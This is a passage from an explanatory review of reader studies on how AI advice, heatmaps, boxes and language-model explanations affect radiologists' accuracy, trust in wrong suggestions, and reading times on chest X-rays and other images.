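Participants ranked the heatmap below no explanation, whereas most of the Melbourne radiologists had preferred a display with an image overlay. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Overestimating an AI could well lead people to follow its mistakes, and participants did so most often when the explanation was text. The heatmap sometimes helped because it exposed the software's weaknesses, which may also be why it was unpopular.

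### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A later experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion about text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists' accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step than without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2). The researchers attribute the benefit partly to radiologists catching the model's errors.

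The experiment differed from the Oxford one in almost every respect:

| | Oxford | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 85 students and doctors, not specialist radiologists | 101 American radiologists |
| Cases | 80 chest X-rays | 20 published teaching cases with CT or MRI images |
| Task | Judge whether one named finding is present | Name the diagnosis in free text |
| Design | Everyone used all four displays | Each radiologist used one display |
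| AI advice | Identical in all displays | Varied with the type of text |
| Comparison | Advice without an explanation | No AI, a short answer or a list of diagnoses |

The 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of the advice itself, so the better comparison is with the group that saw GPT-4's standard answer, a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The gain over that group was 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2 (p = .040). Radiologists who saw a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, scored only 2.5 points higher than those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

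Even the 7.2-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the explanation alone, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly that way and 15 with the standard prompt. A single case would change accuracy by five percentage points if every radiologist got it wrong with one text and right with the other, so better advice could account for a large part of the gain.

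Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step text kept its advantage over the standard answer, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times as high (p = .016). The second check included only cases where the formats were all correct or all incorrect. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard answer and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The team notes that this check discards the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Still, the list scored highest in this subset after being the least helpful of the three formats across all cases, which suggests that much of the original ranking came from the content of GPT-4's advice and not from the format of its explanations.

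When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step text in 30.4% of cases and the standard answer in 30.6%, so these figures don't show that the reasoning helped them catch errors. The step-by-step text looks protective only when compared with the list, whose top suggestion they followed 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete and discourages readers from thinking of a sixth.

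So the two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the Oxford experiment, readers given wrong advice made more errors with a text explanation than with a heatmap. Spitzer and colleagues had no heatmap group, and their radiologists accepted about as many of the model's errors with the longer text as with a short answer. Their model alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so anything that made the radiologists follow it more often would tend to raise their scores.

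The tasks matter too. Someone who must name a disease from scratch can fail to think of it, and a model's answer can supply it, but the Oxford participants already had the name in front of them. The teaching cases also gave radiologists a case description to check the reasoning against. In one example, the description reports a mass in the eye socket, masses in the liver and years of blindness in that eye, and GPT-4's reasoning goes through these facts one by one, so a reader can confirm them in the description. In Oxford, checking a sentence about a hazy area meant interpreting the X-ray, which was what the participants needed help with.

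### Do better reasons make wrong advice more convincing?

A Seoul study of chest images tested this more directly. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026), ten readers judged 100 cases with X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images and saw diagnoses and reasons from language models. Jiyoung Song and colleagues used two set-ups. In the strong one, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the weak one, GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The study therefore included far more wrong advice than the Oxford experiment.

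When the AI gave better reasons, readers rejected fewer of its right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but accepted more of its wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, for example, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise the share to about 42%. In one case, the AI mistook a solitary fibrous tumour, which grows in the lung lining, for a synovial sarcoma. Its reasons scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the AI correctly identified a fungal infection and its reasons scored 5. All five readers chose the right diagnosis, including three who had first got it wrong.

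This is the same pattern as in Oxford, with different software and a wider range of images. It also has the same weakness. A model can give better reasons for a wrong diagnosis when the case resembles that disease, so readers might have accepted some of those suggestions even if the model had given no reasons.

Participants in Wagner and Schlippe's survey preferred a box with a written report, which they rated 3.88 out of 5 for usability in practice, compared with 2.88 for a heatmap with a report and 2.42 for a heatmap alone. The Oxford team's combined display might therefore have been more popular with a box instead of a heatmap. However, the survey can't show which display was safest, because each came with only one right and one wrong diagnosis. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

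In the Seoul study, more expert readers had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), after adjustment for other factors such as the quality of the reasons. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people without specialist training, so experienced radiologists might have resisted the misleading texts better.

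## Complete AI tools that include heatmaps: accuracy and reading time

The displays in the Oxford experiment all gave the same advice. Most chest X-ray reader studies instead compare how well doctors read with a complete AI tool and with no AI. The tool names a finding, often scores it, and marks it on the image, so any of these could improve their reading. In the UCLA experiment, nearly all the benefit of a correct label with a heatmap came from the label.

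Studies of whole tools are still useful to a hospital, which has to decide whether to buy the whole tool. The AI in these studies usually makes its own mistakes. Some of the studies use a routine mix of patients, and several measure reading time.

### Four commercial tools in Munich

In 2026, Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial tools on 1,861 X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the cases once without AI and once with each tool, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for infiltrates (hazy areas, often caused by infection), fluid around the lung, masses in the middle of the chest, pneumothorax and nodules. The reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where available.

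None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid and nodules, some radiologists did worse with some tools because they reported more false positives. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, and three read faster, saving 6 to 17 seconds per case. EMJ's account doesn't describe how the tools marked their findings, so these results don't distinguish the effect of heatmaps from that of boxes.

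The routine mix of patients may help explain why accuracy did not rise. Suppose 5 of 100 patients have a nodule. If a tool raises the share of nodules found from 60% to 70%, the radiologist correctly identifies half a patient more on average. If it also raises false alarms from 5% to 7% of the other patients, the radiologist wrongly flags almost two more. The same tool would look clearly beneficial in a set where half the patients have a nodule.

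Some of the extra false positives may also have been real findings. If the AI marked a nodule that the original clinical report had missed, a radiologist who agreed would be counted as making a false positive unless a CT had shown the nodule. Five radiologists, four tools and five kinds of finding also give 100 possible comparisons, so a few drops in accuracy could be due to chance.

Some of the time saving may have come from practice rather than from the AI. EMJ mentions a random order of cases but not of the five conditions, so the radiologists may all have started without AI.

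### Pneumothorax in patients lying down

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, detecting a pneumothorax in patients lying on their backs. In that position, much of the air collects at the front of the chest, where an X-ray shows it poorly. Six intensivists at the University of Tokyo Hospital, three specialists and three residents, read the X-rays with CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product. The images came from 114 sides of the chest with a pneumothorax and 340 without, all checked against CT. Each doctor read a different selection.

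CXR-AID marks suspicious areas with a heatmap that runs from blue (low probability) to red (high probability). It looks for nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and pneumothorax, but the heatmap does not show which of the three it has found. The heatmap is therefore the advice itself, and the doctor has to interpret it.

For each X-ray, the doctors recorded a diagnosis, then saw the heatmap and recorded a final one.

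| | Before the heatmap | After the heatmap | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: pneumothoraces found | 46.8% | 57.3% | < .001 |
| Residents: sides without one judged correctly | 96.7% | 96.2% | .59 |
| Specialists: pneumothoraces found | 65.6% | 68.0% | .32 |
| Specialists: sides without one judged correctly | 90.9% | 95.6% | .02 |

The residents gained most on large pneumothoraces, those more than 35 mm deep on CT, which may need a chest tube. They found 71.4% of these before seeing the heatmap and 88.9% after. The software alone found 97.4%, so the residents still missed some that it had marked. They may have mistaken a heatmap patch that didn't name the finding for a sign of something else, such as pneumonia.

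The specialists improved by withdrawing false alarms, as readers with heatmaps did in the ETH Zurich and LMU Munich experiment. Seeing no heatmap on an X-ray probably reassured them. That reassurance is risky with small pneumothoraces, because the software found only 44.9% of them. However, the specialists did not find fewer pneumothoraces overall.

Every reader looked at each X-ray twice, and no group took a second look without a heatmap, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Nakamura and colleagues did not report reading times.

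### A better and a worse AI

RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes the Seoul experiment with 30 readers, which also tested what happens when the AI is less accurate. Twenty thoracic radiologists with 5 to 18 years of experience and ten residents first read 120 X-rays without AI. Sixty of the X-rays were normal, and the other 60 showed a total of 63 cancers.

The researchers then divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. Both groups read the same X-rays again, one with an AI trained on the full data set and the other with an AI trained on a tenth of it. The readers did not know that there were two AIs. The AI marked suspected nodules with a coloured map that ran from blue to red as the probability rose.

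| X-rays judged correctly by the AI alone | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 85% | 45% |
| Hard | 39% | 28% |

Readers who used the high-accuracy AI found 63% of the cancers, up from 53%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Neither figure improved for readers who used the low-accuracy AI. Both groups were reading the images for the second time, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

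Chang Min Park, who led the study, said AI helps only when it performs at least as well as the reader. But judging from the published percentages and confidence intervals, the low-accuracy AI found 36 of the 63 cancers (57%), slightly more than the readers had found unaided. It may have added little because it found mostly the same cancers as they did.

Readers also changed their answers more often with the high-accuracy AI. The researchers call this susceptibility and include changes for the better, whereas Gaube and colleagues used the word for accepting wrong advice.

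Park thinks that reading so many images gave readers confidence in the high-accuracy AI. They could have noticed its quality on the easy images, where it made no errors and the low-accuracy AI made about four. But they may also have judged each suggestion on its merits. A real cancer is often visible once someone points it out, while a false alarm has less to support it. Their more frequent changes would then be a sign of good judgement. Giving both groups some identical wrong suggestions would help to separate the two explanations. If general trust were responsible, readers with the high-accuracy AI would accept more of these suggestions.

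The number of changes also depends on how often the AI and the reader disagree, because the reader has a reason to switch only when they disagree. The two AIs' maps could also have differed in how convincing they looked, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy on trust.

In one case, a radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a cancer in the upper right lung of a 65-year-old man. In the second session, the low-accuracy AI classified the X-ray as normal, and the radiologist changed the answer to match. CT showed a 3 cm mass, which proved to be an invasive adenocarcinoma. A poorly placed heatmap could not have caused this error, because the AI had found nothing to mark.

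### Gains in earlier studies

Earlier studies of whole tools were more favourable. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital had six readers, from residents to senior radiologists, report on 497 X-rays with and without Lunit's Insight CXR. The software offered a colour heatmap, a greyscale contour map, a combination of the two and a single-colour map. Morton (2022), in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, gives these detection rates:

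| Finding | AI alone | Readers without AI | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 82.5% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| Pneumonia | 88.7% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Fluid around the lung | 87.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 79.2% | 96.5% |

Specificity held steady, and readers spent 3.9 fewer seconds on each report. Morton lists all four gains as significant at p < .001. That is hard to believe for fluid, where the gain is about one extra case out of 149 per reader. The readers accepted nearly all the AI's help with pneumothorax but much less of its help with nodules, which suggests underreliance there.

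Ahn and colleagues' results do not show which of the four styles worked best. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* compared three styles on 249 X-rays from emergency patients, using an earlier version of the same software. The five trainees detected 68.2% of abnormal X-rays with an outline and a numerical score, 70.3% with a heatmap and 71.5% with both. Only the difference between the outline and the combination was significant (p = .007). It amounted to about five more abnormal X-rays per trainee. The AI alone detected 84.6%, so the trainees rejected many correct findings with every style. They had some reason to be sceptical, because the AI also raised false alarms on 30% of the X-rays without a significant abnormality.

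In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that draws coloured boxes instead of a heatmap. Each box belongs to one of eight broad categories, such as lungs, bones or hardware. Six radiologists and 18 internists, family doctors and emergency doctors read 238 cases with and without the tool, at least 28 days apart. In the first session, each doctor had the tool for half the cases, so practice could not favour either condition.

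The average AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.874, and every doctor improved. Radiologists' AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.900, and internists' from 0.800 to 0.895. The doctors found 85.6% of abnormalities, up from 75.7%, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

The size of the gain is less certain than the paper's 95% interval of 0.101 to 0.102 suggests. That interval is far too narrow for 24 readers, and the team's own power calculation implies something closer to 0.08 to 0.12. The tool's developers also ran the study. Seventeen radiologists labelled the training images, and seventeen, apparently the same people, set the reference diagnoses. Doctors using the tool may therefore have learned some of the panel's habits as well as better detection. More than a fifth of the panel's positive labels were for hardware, so part of the gain could come from noting devices rather than finding disease.

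### What reading time includes

Total reading time runs from opening the image to finishing the answer or report, including any time spent checking the AI. The Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment measured time on the advice, which starts only when the advice appears. The ETH Zurich and Oxford experiments measured time per decision, which covers the image, the advice and one answer about a named finding, with no report to write. The four seconds that boxes saved at Johns Hopkins and Maryland are therefore not comparable with the 6 to 17 seconds in Munich.

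A study in which doctors read each image first without AI and then with it cannot show that AI saves time. If a doctor spends 20 seconds on an X-ray and another 5 after the heatmap appears, the total is more than 20 seconds however useful the heatmap was. Comparing the 5 seconds with the 20 would suggest a large saving only because the doctor had already done most of the reading.

Using different images with and without AI does not solve the problem if radiologists always read with the AI second. In a contest described in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists took about 66 seconds per image for 50 X-rays without AI and 39 seconds for the next 50 with it. Practice, easier images or the AI could explain the difference. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) raised a similar objection to earlier accuracy studies and used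 a randomized crossover to avoid it.

The way doctors write their reports can affect reading time more than the AI does. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students reported on 35 X-rays from intensive care. They took 88 seconds per X-ray when typing freely, 37 with a structured form and 25 when an AI had filled in the form beforehand. The AI put no marks on the image. Comparing only free typing with the AI-filled form would have suggested that the AI saved 63 seconds, but 51 of those came with the form. The order of the three methods was fixed here as well, so practice may have inflated both savings.

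### Do marks save time?

The largest set of reading times comes from daily practice at a Korean hospital. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 X-rays. The AI results consisted of a contour map, abbreviations for the findings and a score for each finding. They were available for two months and hidden for another two.

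| Study | What the time covers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, non-radiologists | Judging one case in eight categories | 107 s | 98.5 s |
| Anderson and colleagues, radiologists | Judging one case in eight categories | 69.5 s | 67.5 s |
| Shin and colleagues, all X-rays | Opening the X-ray to writing the report | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |
| Shin and colleagues, AI found nothing | Opening the X-ray to writing the report | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
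| Shin and colleagues, AI found something | Opening the X-ray to writing the report | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

The Korean radiologists saved time only on X-rays where the AI found nothing to mark, so its marks can't explain the saving. The radiologists probably worked faster because the AI's negative result reassured them, which is helpful when the result is right. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how often they were wrongly reassured.

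The X-rays were also easier in the months with AI, when the software flagged 37.4% of them, compared with 44.5% in the other months. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have used the scores on the worklist to pick out normal images. The published figures imply that the time saved would have been about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5 if the share of flagged X-rays had been the same in both periods. The team also left out readings longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, which may have included some of the hardest cases.

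Another Korean study, which Shin and colleagues discuss, found the opposite in people attending health checks. The typical reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, and the increase came from normal X-rays. The patients and software version differed, so the effect on time may depend heavily on where a hospital uses the tool.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 X-rays with and without boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule, their eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image. They looked at the nodule for longer and covered more of the lungs. The session with boxes came first, so practice may have shortened the later readings without boxes and exaggerated the delay.

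One of the three readers typically spent about five seconds on an image with a correct box, looked at about half of the lung area, and agreed with the boxes, or their absence, on 94.6% of all the X-rays. This was the radiologist who did much worse in the session with boxes on X-rays where the AI had missed a finding. One reader is weak evidence, but the combination of fast reading and worse performance is a reason to measure speed and errors together.

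Belde, Kapaj and Fabrikant tracked the eye movements of six residents and six chest specialists on 50 X-rays before, during and after they used an AI that showed marks and confidence scores. They divided each image into a grid and compared the order in which the readers looked at its cells. The residents' viewing became less systematic with AI and stayed that way afterwards, while the specialists' hardly changed. Less systematic viewing is not necessarily a worse search, since marks in different places should draw the eyes along different routes. But that would not explain why the residents' viewing stayed less systematic after the marks were gone.
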